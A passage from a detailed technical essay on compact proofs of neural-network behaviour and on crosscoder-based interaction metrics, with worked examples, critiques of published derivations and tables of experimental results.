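To see why, take a wrong answer. Let s be the lead over the right answer that it gets from the direct path, vᵢ the lead it gets when the head copies position i, and wᵢ the exponential of that position's attention score. If we ignore the small effects of position, the wrong answer loses when

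s + (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) < 0

Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, gives

w₁(s + v₁) + w₂(s + v₂) + w₃(s + v₃) + w₄(s + v₄) < 0

For a given last number, each term depends only on the number at its own position, so the contributions are additive. Suppose that for the input (7, 15, 40, 31), the terms are 3 for 7, 5 for 15, −10 for 40 and −1 for 31. The total is −3, halfway between the totals for two simpler inputs, −5 for (7, 7, 40, 31) and −1 for (15, 15, 40, 31). So if the model is right on both of the simpler inputs, it must be right on the mixed one.

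Because of this additivity, the program can test the other numbers one at a time instead of in pairs. If the largest number is 40 and the last is 31, each of the two remaining positions has 40 candidates, which makes 1,600 ordered pairs. If 38 of the 40 candidates pass, the program can certify 3 · 38² = 4,332 of the 4,800 inputs of this type. The factor of 3 counts the possible positions of the largest number.

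The bound is still lower than the true accuracy because the program makes some unrealistic assumptions to save time. For example, it picks the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each position, although the model can give only one wrong answer at a time.

The reduction in computation is much greater for longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as were used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

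### The sub-cubic proof

To avoid going through triples, the program has to treat many numbers as a single case. The sub-cubic proof does this by relying on the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. If the largest number is 40, the program might group all numbers up to 38. It treats each number in the group as if it attracted as much attention as the most attractive one and did as much damage when copied as the most harmful one, though these may be two different numbers. It counts inputs that contain a 39 as wrong because 39 is too close to 40 to be in the group.

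The program also considers the direct path separately from the copying step. This can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose we need the lowest possible value of f + g, and there are two cases:

- f is 10 or 11, and g is −10
- f is −10 or −9, and g is 10

The lowest possible value of f + g is 0. Adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives −20, but these values come from different cases. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this gap with an averaging trick. They move the average of f in each case to g, so that g becomes 0.5 in both cases. The rest of f is then at least −0.5, so the bound is 0, the true minimum. In the sub-cubic proof, this trick roughly doubled the guaranteed accuracy, from 0.349 to 0.702, with almost no extra computation.

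### A guarantee of three in a million

Gross and colleagues then tried to avoid multiplying out large matrices. They replaced the table of attention scores, the direct path, or both, with a low-rank approximation and a bound on the remainder. The result depended heavily on how they bounded the remainder:

| Approximated part | Bound from singular values alone | Bound with better methods |
|---|---|---|
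| Attention scores | 0.284 | 0.675 |
| Direct path | 0.0000034 | 0.633 |
| Both | 0.0000034 | 0.610 |

A guarantee of 0.0000034 covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. These are probably inputs that repeat the same number four times. The program checks the 64 such inputs separately, and copying works for all but the smallest seven or so numbers. On every other input, the worst case for the direct path outweighs everything else.

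The direct path is harmless in practice, because its entries are around 2.5, whereas copying the right number gives that number an average lead of about 22. But singular values only limit the overall size of the remainder, so the proof has to allow for all of it favouring a single wrong answer. The better method adds up how much each part of the remainder could favour one answer over another.

The low-rank versions didn't reduce the number of operations in these small models, but in larger models they would reduce the computation needed to check the approximated parts. Checking the copying step still took a lot of computation in every version because the researchers had no compact explanation of how the matrices produce the copying.

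Shorter proofs tended to have looser bounds, even though they used more understanding of the model. This is unsurprising, since a shorter description usually loses some detail. A fairer comparison applies the same proof strategy to different models. One strategy approximated the table of attention scores as rank one, and the table's closeness to rank one explained about 41% of the variation in the tightness of the bound across models. A more accurate explanation therefore seems to give a tighter bound at the same length, although much of the variation has other causes.

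### Small errors that compound

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Each is roughly a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. If the noise really is random, most of it cancels in the product, but a compact proof can't assume this.

These models have 32 dimensions, so each entry of the product is a sum of 32 · 32 · 32 = 32,768 terms. If the terms are all the same size and have random signs, their sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term (the square root of 32,768). In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the sum is 32,768 times the size of one term. The worst-case bound is then about 181 times too high, even if we know the exact size of every entry in every matrix.

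Gross and colleagues found that approximating each matrix separately gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and a trivial guarantee. Even with better methods, using this little computation on the scores gave a guarantee of only 0.316.

They identified such compounding errors as the main obstacle to compact proofs. The size of each remainder is easy to measure, but the bound depends on whether the remainders add up or cancel when combined. Testing them one at a time could miss this, as with any interaction.

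For a chain of matrices, one can settle the question by multiplying them out. Gross told Filan that this doesn't take too much compute even in a large network, but that nonlinear layers between the matrices make the question much harder to settle. One then has to consider all the ways the nonlinearities might interact, which can take as much compute as running the model on every input.

Superposition adds to the difficulty because some of the apparent noise comes from features that the model needs for other tasks, so training can't simply remove it. The directions of these features may all be nearly perpendicular, but confirming this generally requires checking every pair. Gross compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses.

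One response is to accept guarantees about typical rather than worst-case behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the study, is working on mathematical explanations for this purpose, as its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes.

### Modular addition

The models that find the largest number have no neurons, so they lack the part of most networks that is hardest to analyze. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59 and has an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Earlier researchers had described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed what it does only by running it on every input.

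The model represents numbers as angles. For a frequency k, which is a multiple of 2π/59, the MLP layer receives the angle s = k(a + b)/2 and has to produce twice that angle. Doubling an angle requires products:

sin 2s = 2 · sin s · cos s

cos 2s = (cos s)² − (sin s)²

If we take sin s and cos s as the input features, the formula for sin 2s is an interaction between them. No single ReLU neuron can multiply two features, but the neurons can do it together. Each neuron has its own angle φ. It outputs ReLU(cos(s + φ)) and supports each possible answer c with a weight of cos(kc + 2φ). If the neurons' angles are spread around the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

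∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

The result is largest when c is the correct answer. In effect, each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. The real output also has a factor that depends on a − b and is close to zero for some inputs. A weaker second frequency in each neuron compensates for this.

The explanation leads to a proof that takes little compute because the error of such a sum has a simple bound. The bound depends on how far apart the rectangles are and on the curve's maximum slope, which is at most 2. Neither depends on a, b or c, so one calculation over the 512 neurons covers every input.

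For the four frequencies in the main model, the guaranteed upper bounds on relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. These figures are for the MLP layer's output and don't guarantee the model's accuracy. Yip and colleagues count any relative error bound below 1 as non-vacuous, but this is a low standard because a naive bound already gives 0.85. Across 100 other models that fit the pattern well enough to test, the integral was a good approximation for 82% of frequencies. The median bound was 0.40, which is clearly better than 0.85 but still far from the true error.

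The guarantees are loose because the approximation is more accurate than anyone can yet explain. Where the rectangles overestimate the area, they often underestimate it nearby, so the errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to account for this cancellation.

### Choosing between explanations of group operations

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations of the same networks. Their main task uses the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings, the network has to output the result of doing one after the other.

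Researchers had previously explained such networks in two ways. In one explanation, the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In the other, each neuron treats certain sets of reorderings, called cosets, as equivalent. Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights. In a typical case, the network learns five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each reordering rearranges these points. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of points.

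If a network follows this pattern exactly, its symmetry makes checking one pair of reorderings enough for all 14,400. The program therefore builds an idealised network from the explanation and runs it once. It then calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct if the idealised network's lead for the right answer is greater than this distance.

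| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy over 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Swapped points | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. In 55 networks, Wu and colleagues found no departure from their explanation, and the guarantee averaged 91.7%. These networks account for the entire 50.4%, so the guarantee for the other 45 must have been close to zero. In those 45, the pattern was incomplete or one of its vectors varied when it should have been constant. The researchers looked for such departures after seeing which proofs failed, so the 91.7% may be somewhat inflated.

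The test is much better at confirming an explanation than at refuting one. A high guarantee is strong evidence that the swapped points describe how a network works, because the bound holds for every input. The zeros for cosets could partly reflect an inefficient proof. The cosets are real, because any neuron that follows the swapped-points pattern must also show the coset and matrix patterns that earlier researchers described. The new explanation therefore mostly completes the old ones.

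Ordinary interventions were less informative in this case. Wu and colleagues repeated experiments that had seemed to support the coset explanation, this time on a network for which they knew the explanation couldn't hold, and the results still seemed to support it.

### Does a short proof mean that anyone understands the model?

A sceptic could say that the length of a proof measures how compressible a computation is, not how well people understand it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses methods by the qualities of a good explanation, credits compact proofs with measuring accuracy and simplicity. But a program can be fast and give a tight bound even if nobody can follow how it works. An automated search might find such a program, along with a hint made up only of unlabelled numbers.

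The experiments partly support the sceptic. The averaging trick doubled a bound mainly through better bookkeeping. Researchers learned something true about the networks from the coset explanation, but it scored zero. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights. Proof length can also fall without anyone learning anything. Gross pointed out to Filan that models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only a fraction of their weights on each input, should have shorter proofs than their size suggests. It therefore makes sense to compare a proof with brute force on the same model rather than compare proof lengths across models.

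On the other hand, the measure is hard to satisfy with an empty explanation. "It computes the maximum" is a short and nearly perfect description of the small transformers' behavior, but it proves nothing about a particular model until someone connects it to the weights. Gross therefore distinguishes compressing a network from compressing the record of running it on all its inputs. A sparse dictionary can have far more features than the network has dimensions and still shorten that record, because few features are active on each input.

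The sceptic seems right that compact proofs don't measure whether a person understands a model. A short proof with a tight bound shows that the computation has structure someone could understand, but testing whether people do understand it requires a separate experiment.

Failed proofs have had a more practical use in finding gaps in explanations. When Wu and colleagues tried to prove bounds for some networks, they discovered that their explanation didn't fit them. Gross reported something similar for modular addition, where each obstacle to shortening the proof turned out to be something the researchers didn't yet understand, such as why the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel so well.

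## Turning a crosscoder into a proof

For each proof in the previous section, researchers first had to work out by hand how one small network performs one task. Nobody can do this for everything a language model does. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes using a crosscoder as the explanation instead, so that one general argument would work for any model with a trained crosscoder. The argument doesn't yet give a useful guarantee for a whole model, but one of its error terms leads to the interaction metric, which scores pairs of features at individual neurons.

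### Bounding the loss

The derivation treats a network as a chain of layers. Layer l applies a function fₗ to the previous layer's activation, so hˡ = fₗ(hˡ⁻¹), where h⁰ is the input. For simplicity, the derivation leaves out the other token positions and the conversion of tokens to activations and back. The loss is then the distance between the last activation, hᴸ, and a target y.

For each token, the proof also has a list u of feature strengths, and the crosscoder reconstructs the activation at layer l as Dˡu. The decoder has no biases here because it would be unclear which features they belonged to.

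Going from the last activation to the target by way of the reconstruction can't be shorter than going there directly, so

‖hᴸ − y‖ ≤ ‖hᴸ − Dᴸu‖ + ‖Dᴸu − y‖

If the reconstruction is at most 0.3 from the last activation and at most 0.5 from the target, the loss is at most 0.8. Averaging such bounds over a dataset gives an upper bound on the model's average loss on that dataset.

The last term takes little computation. Most of the experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories. Its activations have 768 numbers, and about 20 crosscoder features are active per token, so a reconstruction takes about 15,000 multiplications, compared with about 28 million for running the four layers.

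The other term, ‖hᴸ − Dᴸu‖, is difficult to bound directly because computing hᴸ means running the model. The proof instead starts from the input, where the error ‖h⁰ − D⁰u‖ can be measured, and works forward, bounding the error one layer at a time.

The strengths in u normally come from the crosscoder's encoder, but the proof doesn't rely on this. If u is wrong, the bound is looser but still true, as with the hints that Wu and colleagues allow. The proof can therefore leave out the encoder's computation.

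### Why the layers should share one list

With a separate SAE for each layer, every token would have a different list of feature strengths at each layer. The proof would then need rules for getting from one list to the next. Those rules are the feature circuit, which researchers usually don't have.

A crosscoder keeps each feature's strength the same across layers and changes only its direction, so it predicts each layer's output. If feature i has strength uᵢ, with direction dᵢ before the layer and dᵢ′ after it, the layer should turn u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … into u₁d₁′ + u₂d₂′ + ….

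Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features persist through five layers and combine into a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder needs three.

A drawback of the shared list is that it contains the result of the computation from the start. The encoder reads all layers, including those after the combination, so the third feature already has a strength in u at the first layer, even though its direction has length zero until the layer where it appears. The proof still has to show that the network produces this result.

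### Carrying the error from layer to layer

Suppose the proof has already shown that the reconstruction before layer l is at most εₗ₋₁ from the true activation. To bound the error after the layer, it compares both with what the layer would output if it received the reconstruction:

‖hˡ − Dˡu‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(hˡ⁻¹) − fₗ(Dˡ⁻¹u)‖ + ‖fₗ(Dˡ⁻¹u) − Dˡu‖

The first term on the right is the old error after it has passed through the layer. How much it can grow depends on the layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number K such that

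‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) explains that ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and that a matrix's Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value. The constant of a chain of functions is no larger than the product of their individual constants. Some functions, such as the exponential, have no Lipschitz constant because they become steeper without limit.

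The second term, ‖fₗ(Dˡ⁻¹u) − Dˡu‖, is the feature transition error. It measures how far the layer's output, given the old reconstruction, is from the new reconstruction. If δₗ is a bound on it, then

εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

This is stricter than usual practice in interpretability, because every approximation here adds to the final bound. Shi and colleagues note that when researchers trace a computation through transcoders, their attributions include no bound on the transcoders' approximation error.

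The result can grow very quickly. Suppose the input error is zero, every layer has a constant of 3, and every layer adds a new error of 0.1. After eight layers, the bounds are

0.1, 0.4, 1.3, 4.0, 12.1, 36.4, 109.3 and 328.0

The first layer's error accounts for about 219 of the final bound of 328, because each of the seven later layers triples it. The last layer's error adds only 0.1. If the constant were 1 instead of 3, the final bound would be 0.8.

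If the direction that reads off each token's logit has length 1, an error of 328 could shift any logit by 328 and the model's standard prediction loss by up to 656. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8, so the bound is vacuous.

A constant of 3 is not unusually high. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if the added part has a constant of 2, the whole layer can have a constant of 3. Even if the added part has a constant of 1, the bound can double at every layer.

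In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the size of a model's weights throughout training to guarantee a finite constant. They also replaced the usual sum in the residual stream with a weighted average, which prevents the doubling if each layer's constant is at most 1. A model with 145 million parameters and an overall constant below 10 predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to relax the limits so far that the guaranteed constant rose to 10²⁶⁴.

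The true constant is probably far smaller. On 393,000 tokens, no entry of any activation in that model exceeded 160, while the ordinary model reached 148,480. Small activations suggest that the model operates far from the worst case, though they don't directly measure how sensitive it is to errors.

Multiplying Lipschitz constants can also loosen the bound, even when each constant is exact. If one matrix triples the first coordinate and the next triples the second, each has a constant of 3 and the product is 9, but together they stretch no input more than threefold. Computing the exact constant of a whole network is NP-hard, so researchers usually use looser bounds.

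The recursion needs Kₗ only for inputs between the true activation and its reconstruction, so a constant for that small region would be enough. But the region grows with the error bound, and finding a separate constant for each token takes extra computation.

### Single features and interactions

The program could compute each feature transition error exactly by running the layer on the reconstruction. Doing this for every layer and token would take as much computation as running the model, so the proof would save no computation.

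The researchers instead approximate the layer with a separate function gᵢ for each feature, which depends only on that feature's strength. If x = Dˡ⁻¹u is the old reconstruction and x′ = Dˡu is the new one, then

‖f(x) − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − Σ gᵢ(uᵢ)‖ + Σ ‖gᵢ(uᵢ) − uᵢdᵢ′‖

The last sum contains one error per feature. Each error depends only on the strength of its feature, so the program can tabulate it in advance. With 1,536 features and 100 strengths for each, the table for one layer has 153,600 entries, and the program looks up only about 20 of them per token. A rigorous proof would also have to bound the error for strengths that fall between two entries.

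The other term, ‖f(x) − Σ gᵢ(uᵢ)‖, is the interaction error. It is zero if the linear interaction assumption holds, meaning that the layer acts on each feature separately.

The researchers require gᵢ(0) = 0, so that inactive features contribute nothing. A layer with biases usually has a nonzero output even when no feature is active, so the approximation also needs a constant, f(0), which their formula omits. A natural choice for gᵢ is then the effect of feature i alone, f(uᵢdᵢ) − f(0). With this choice, the interaction error for two active features equals the length of their second difference.

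The split can make the bound worse. Suppose the crosscoder perfectly reconstructs the activations on both sides of the layer that combines two features into a third. The feature transition error is then 0. But the separate functions predict only the two old features, because the third has no direction before this layer. If the third feature contributes a vector of length 1, the interaction error is 1, and so is the single-feature error, because the new reconstruction contains a feature that the separate functions don't predict. The bound is therefore 2, although the true error is 0. Adding a term for the pair would remove both errors, and a feature circuit could supply this kind of information.

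### Keeping one feature per neuron

For MLP layers, the researchers choose a cruder approximation. A neuron's input is a sum of contributions and a bias:

c₁ + c₂ + … + b, with cᵢ = uᵢ · (w · dᵢ)

Here w is the list of the neuron's input weights. The dominant feature is the one whose contribution has the largest absolute value. The approximation keeps only this feature.

Suppose feature i is dominant and the other contributions add up to r. The neuron really outputs ReLU(cᵢ + r + b), while the approximation gives ReLU(cᵢ + b). ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so

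|ReLU(cᵢ + r + b) − ReLU(cᵢ + b)| ≤ |r|

The size of r is at most the sum of the absolute values of the dropped contributions. For example, if four features contribute 5, −2, 1 and −0.5 to a neuron with no bias, the neuron outputs 3.5. The approximation keeps only the 5, so its error is 1.5. The bound is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, which is larger than the error because it ignores the partial cancellation among the dropped contributions.

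The sum of absolute values has the advantage that it assigns a definite share of the bound to each dropped feature. If o is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of output, feature j can be responsible for an error of at most ‖o‖ · |cⱼ|. The researchers define the interaction metric for the dominant feature i and another feature j as

I(i, j) = ‖o‖ · |cⱼ| / N

N is the average length of the residual stream after the layer, divided by its number of dimensions. Dividing by N makes layers easier to compare, but one has to multiply by N again to recover the error bound. The inequality holds whichever feature the approximation keeps, and keeping the largest makes the sum of the rest as small as possible.

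We still have to combine the errors of many neurons. With the usual ratio of four neurons per dimension, an MLP layer in the small story model has 3,072 neurons. Suppose each has an error of 1 and an output vector of length 1 in a random direction. The combined output error then typically has a length of about 55, the square root of 3,072. Adding the errors neuron by neuron, as the metric does, gives 3,072. The proof's bound multiplies the Euclidean norm of the vector of neuron errors, also about 55 here, by the largest singular value of the output matrix. For random directions this value is about 3, so the bound is about 166. The neuron-by-neuron sum is useful for attributing error to pairs of features, but it would give a much looser guarantee.

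### Checking the step and the biases

*Interactions between crosscoder features* justifies dropping the other features with the fact that ReLU(x) is at most |x|, but this isn't enough by itself. If the kept features contribute 3 and the dropped features contribute 2, with no bias, it shows only that the true output is between 0 and 5 and the approximate output is between 0 and 3, so they could differ by as much as 5. The correct limit of 2 requires the stronger fact that ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does.

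The paper's intermediate formula also adds the neuron's bias to every dropped contribution. Suppose the contributions are 3 and 2 and the bias is −2. The neuron outputs 3, but with only the dominant feature it would output 1, so the error is 2. The formula gives |2 − 2| = 0, which is not a valid bound. The final metric correctly leaves the bias out, because both pre-activations include the same bias and it cancels when we subtract them.

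The single-feature functions have a similar problem. As written, each outputs ReLU(b) at a neuron even if its feature is not dominant there. For a neuron with a bias of 1, the 1,535 non-dominant features in the crosscoder would add 1,535 to the approximation. The ReLU(b) term also contradicts the requirement that gᵢ(0) = 0. Subtracting ReLU(b) from each function and counting it once in the constant fixes both problems. The constant should also include the layer's output bias.

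None of these corrections changes the interaction metric.

### The metric and the second difference

The earlier section on definitions used three ReLU neurons, with second differences of +1, 0 and −2. For an output vector of length 1, and without dividing by N, the metric gives 2 for all three:

| Contributions | Bias | True output | Dominant feature only | Error | Metric | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
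| 3 and 2 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 and 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and −2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In the middle row, the two features don't interact, because the neuron only adds their contributions. But an approximation that keeps only one feature omits the other's contribution of 2, and the metric counts this as an interaction.

The interaction metric is therefore an upper bound on the error of a one-feature account, and it doesn't measure how far the features are from additive. It depends only on the size of the smaller contribution, so it doesn't show whether the features reinforce each other, suppress each other or merely add.

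If the score is close to zero for a dominant feature and another feature, the two can't interact strongly at that neuron on that token, because the second difference can't exceed the smaller of their contributions. A high score means only that they might interact strongly.

The metric also has no entry for a pair of non-dominant features, although they can interact. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and 2 to a neuron with a bias of −6. The neuron outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 if either of the smaller two is missing. With the dominant feature present, the two smaller ones have a second difference of +1. The metric instead assigns their contributions to their pairs with the dominant feature.

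An additive approximation would match the usual meaning of interaction better. It keeps all features and adds up their separate effects:

ReLU(b) + Σ [ReLU(cᵢ + b) − ReLU(b)]

Its errors in the three cases are 1, 0 and 2, the sizes of the second differences. Its worst-case error is also no larger than that of the one-feature approximation. To see why, suppose the non-dominant features' positive contributions add up to P and their negative ones to −M. Adding these features to the dominant one changes the neuron's output by between −M and P. The sum of their separate effects lies in the same range, so it differs from the actual change by at most P + M, the same sum of absolute values as before.

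The additive approximation is worse on some inputs. For contributions of 3, 1 and −1 with no bias, the neuron outputs 3. The dominant feature alone also gives 3, but the separate effects add up to 4. The one-feature approximation is also simpler, and it fits the researchers' plan to train crosscoders in which one feature dominates each neuron. But the additive version seems the better starting point for deciding which features interact.

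### Keeping the top m features

The paper also describes a version that keeps the m features with the largest contributions at each neuron. For these, it uses the pair terms of the Shapley-Taylor index, which average a pair's second difference over different backgrounds. As before, it counts each remaining feature by the size of its own contribution.

If r is now the sum of the contributions outside the top m, the error of adding up the top features' separate effects satisfies

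error ≤ |r| + |sum of the pair terms|

The published derivation reaches a similar result by treating ReLU(x + y) as equal to ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). The two can differ. For x = 3 and y = −2, ReLU(x + y) is 1 and ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is 3. In general, ReLU(x + y) ≤ ReLU(x) + ReLU(y), which limits how far the true output can lie above the approximation but not how far below. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, and using this fact instead limits the error in both directions.

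With m = 1 there are no pairs, and the result is the original metric. With m = 2, the single pair term is the second difference, as long as the formula includes the neuron's bias. The three cases then have absolute scores of 1, 0 and 2, instead of 2 each. This removes the false positive in the middle row, but only for the two largest features. A third feature that the neuron merely adds would still count as interacting.

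The cost rises quickly with m. The exact index needs the neuron's output for every subset of the m features:

| Features kept | Subsets per neuron | Outputs per token for 3,072 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12,288 |
| 5 | 32 | 98,304 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 3.1 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.2 billion |

The original metric needs only one contribution per active feature and neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orders as a shortcut, but this doesn't help here because an estimate can't replace an exact value in a proof.

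However, the bound depends only on the sum of the pair terms. Because of the efficiency property, the program can compute this sum from m + 2 outputs: one with all m features, one with none and one for each feature alone. It has to consider every subset only if we want to know how the sum is divided among the pairs.

### What the proof still lacks

The derivation assumes that every layer has a Lipschitz constant, but Kim and colleagues proved that ordinary attention doesn't have one if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a head works on single numbers and uses the product of two numbers as their attention score. If the inputs are 0, 3 and −3, a small change to the 0 changes the head's output at that position by about 6 times as much. If they are 0, 30 and −30, the factor is about 600, because a small shift in attention changes the output more when the other inputs are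 further apart.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that attention has a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded. It argues that this is enough in practice, since a model has only finitely many possible inputs. For a proof, the size of the constant also matters. The activations are known only to within the current error bound, so a larger bound allows a wider range of possible inputs and may require a larger constant.

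The researchers have split attention scores into pairs of features, but they haven't worked out how to combine this with softmax and the value-output part in a complete proof.

They haven't analysed layer normalisation in detail either. It divides an activation by the spread of its entries, so a small error can grow about a hundredfold if the spread is 0.01. The spread also depends on all active features, so each feature affects the scaling of the others. One option is to train models without layer normalisation. Newhouse and colleagues did this for their 145-million-parameter models, but matching the ordinary model took four times as many training tokens.

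The choice of dominant feature causes a different problem. The framework requires each gᵢ to depend only on the strength of feature i, but whether that feature is dominant at a neuron depends on the other features' strengths. The dominant feature is chosen anew for each token, so a table for feature i alone can't contain the right answer.

This choice also removes much of the benefit of the approximation. To find the largest of 20 contributions, the program must compute all 20. Adding them up then takes only 19 more steps and gives the neuron's exact input. Keeping one feature saves computation only if the program can reuse the choice for many tokens. The researchers hope to do this by exploiting patterns in the features that dominate on different inputs.

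They say that current crosscoders leave errors too large for a non-vacuous bound on a whole model. They consider the bounds for a single MLP layer non-vacuous, but they support this with the dominant feature's average share of the contributions and don't report a computed bound. In a standard crosscoder, that share is only 30%. If the absolute contributions to a neuron add up to 10, the dominant feature supplies 3 and the others 7, which can be enough to switch the neuron on or off. The one-feature bound for standard crosscoders therefore seems too loose to be of much use even in one layer.

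The researchers suggest tightening the bounds by finding better ways to split the error and by grouping similar input tokens. They expect this will generally make the proofs longer.

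## What the proof-derived interaction metric finds

The one-feature bound would be tighter if the dominant feature supplied more than 30% of the absolute contributions to a neuron. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to raise this share through training. It also uses the interaction metric to rank and group features, and to look for a trigger planted in a model.

### Training one feature to dominate

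In the main experiments, the 1,536-feature crosscoder reconstructs the activations of TinyStories-Instruct-33M at 17 points before and after the attention and MLP layers. The researchers added an interaction penalty to the crosscoder's reconstruction loss:

penalty = λ · average of |cⱼ|

The average runs over tokens, layers, neurons and all features j except the dominant one. Here cⱼ is feature j's contribution to the neuron's input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the interaction metric, the penalty does not depend on the length of the neuron's output vector, so a neuron that barely affects the residual stream counts as much as one that changes it a lot. The language model's weights stay fixed while the crosscoder trains.

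| Penalty strength | Dominant feature's share | Rise in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | – |
| weak | 60% | almost none |
| λ = 1,000 | 80% | 20% |
| λ = 2,000 | 92% | 25% |

The researchers call the resulting crosscoders computationally sparse. The first doubling probably reduces accuracy so little because many dictionaries reconstruct an activation about equally well. Suppose four features contribute 5, −2, 1 and −0.5 to a neuron. They add up to 3.5, and the dominant share is 5/8.5, or 59%. Another dictionary might reach the same total with contributions of 3 and 0.5, which gives a share of 86%. Both give the same reconstruction loss, so even a weak penalty can determine which one training favors. But each feature direction has to suit thousands of neurons, and past a share of 60% the penalty starts to conflict with accuracy.

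The trade-off looks very similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper describes this range as three orders of magnitude, but the largest model is nominally only about 70 times the size of the smallest. The trade-off also holds for a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters and for crosscoders with up to eight times as many features as the stream has dimensions. These comparisons cover the dominant share and the reconstruction loss, but don't test whether a one-feature account also preserves the larger models' predictions.

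### Keeping only the dominant feature

A feature can supply most of a neuron's input without determining its output, because a small contribution from another feature can push a ReLU across zero. The researchers therefore removed features at each neuron on 10,000 tokens and measured the loss recovered relative to a baseline of zeroing the whole MLP layer.

In the second of the model's four layers, removing the dominant feature from the unpenalised crosscoder did three times as much damage as removing the second largest. With λ = 200, the ratio was eight. With λ = 1,000, removing the dominant feature lowered the score by 0.38, while removing the second largest lowered it by only 0.01.

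They also kept only the dominant feature at each neuron. With λ = 200, this retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. The dominant feature differs between neurons, so many of the roughly 20 active features may still be in use somewhere in the layer. The result therefore doesn't mean that one feature per token is enough.

Stronger penalties degrade the reconstruction more than the reconstruction loss suggests. With λ = 1,000, the reconstruction loss is only 20% higher than without the penalty, but the full reconstruction recovers just half as much loss in the second layer. Reconstruction loss counts all errors of the same size equally, and the extra errors seem to fall where the model is sensitive to them.

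A bigger problem is that the score falls with depth, from an average of more than 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, even with all features in place. Part of this fall may come from the baseline, which is the loss when the layer is zeroed. Suppose a reconstruction raises the model's loss from 2.0 to 2.1. If zeroing the layer raises the loss to 3.0, the score is 0.9, but if zeroing it raises the loss only to 2.12, the score is 0.17. Either way, a crosscoder that scores 0.13 is a poor basis for explaining what the last MLP layer does, whether or not one feature dominates its neurons.

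### Checking against real second differences

The interaction metric treats additive contributions to a neuron's output as interactions, so a lower penalty doesn't by itself mean that features interact less. The researchers checked this with the Shapley-Taylor index, whose pair terms come from second differences. They treated each neuron's output as a function of the active features and sampled random feature orders. Their implementation ran more than 100 times faster than a standard library and agreed with it to within 1%.

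The penalty reduces interactions between the crosscoder's features at the neurons. With it, more of the neurons' output came from single-feature terms and less from pair terms. Ablations that used the index to choose the dominant feature also gave results similar to the original ones. The reduction is partly a matter of arithmetic. A second difference can't exceed the smaller of the two contributions, so shrinking every contribution except the largest also lowers the limit on the pair terms.

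### Do the features stay interpretable?

GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature from 10 tokens that activated it most and 15 that didn't, each with a few words of context. It then decided which of 25 new tokens fitted the description. Sensitivity is the share of activating tokens it recognised, and specificity is the share of non-activating tokens it rejected.

| | Without penalty | λ = 1,000 |
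|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Specificity | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The penalty therefore hardly affects how well people, or at least GPT-4o, can describe the features. But a good description doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs often get similar scores on trained transformers and on ones with random weights, which have learned nothing.

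Features that largely duplicate each other can also pass the test easily. In the penalised crosscoder, one feature is active on the comma after "Once upon a time" and another on the comma after "One day". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9992. The non-activating examples are random tokens, so few will be commas in similar places, and a vague description can therefore score well for both features.

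### Sines and cosines in modular addition

For penalised crosscoders trained on a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, the reconstruction loss rises sharply once the dominant share exceeds 60%.

In the modular addition networks described earlier, a neuron with angle φ receives

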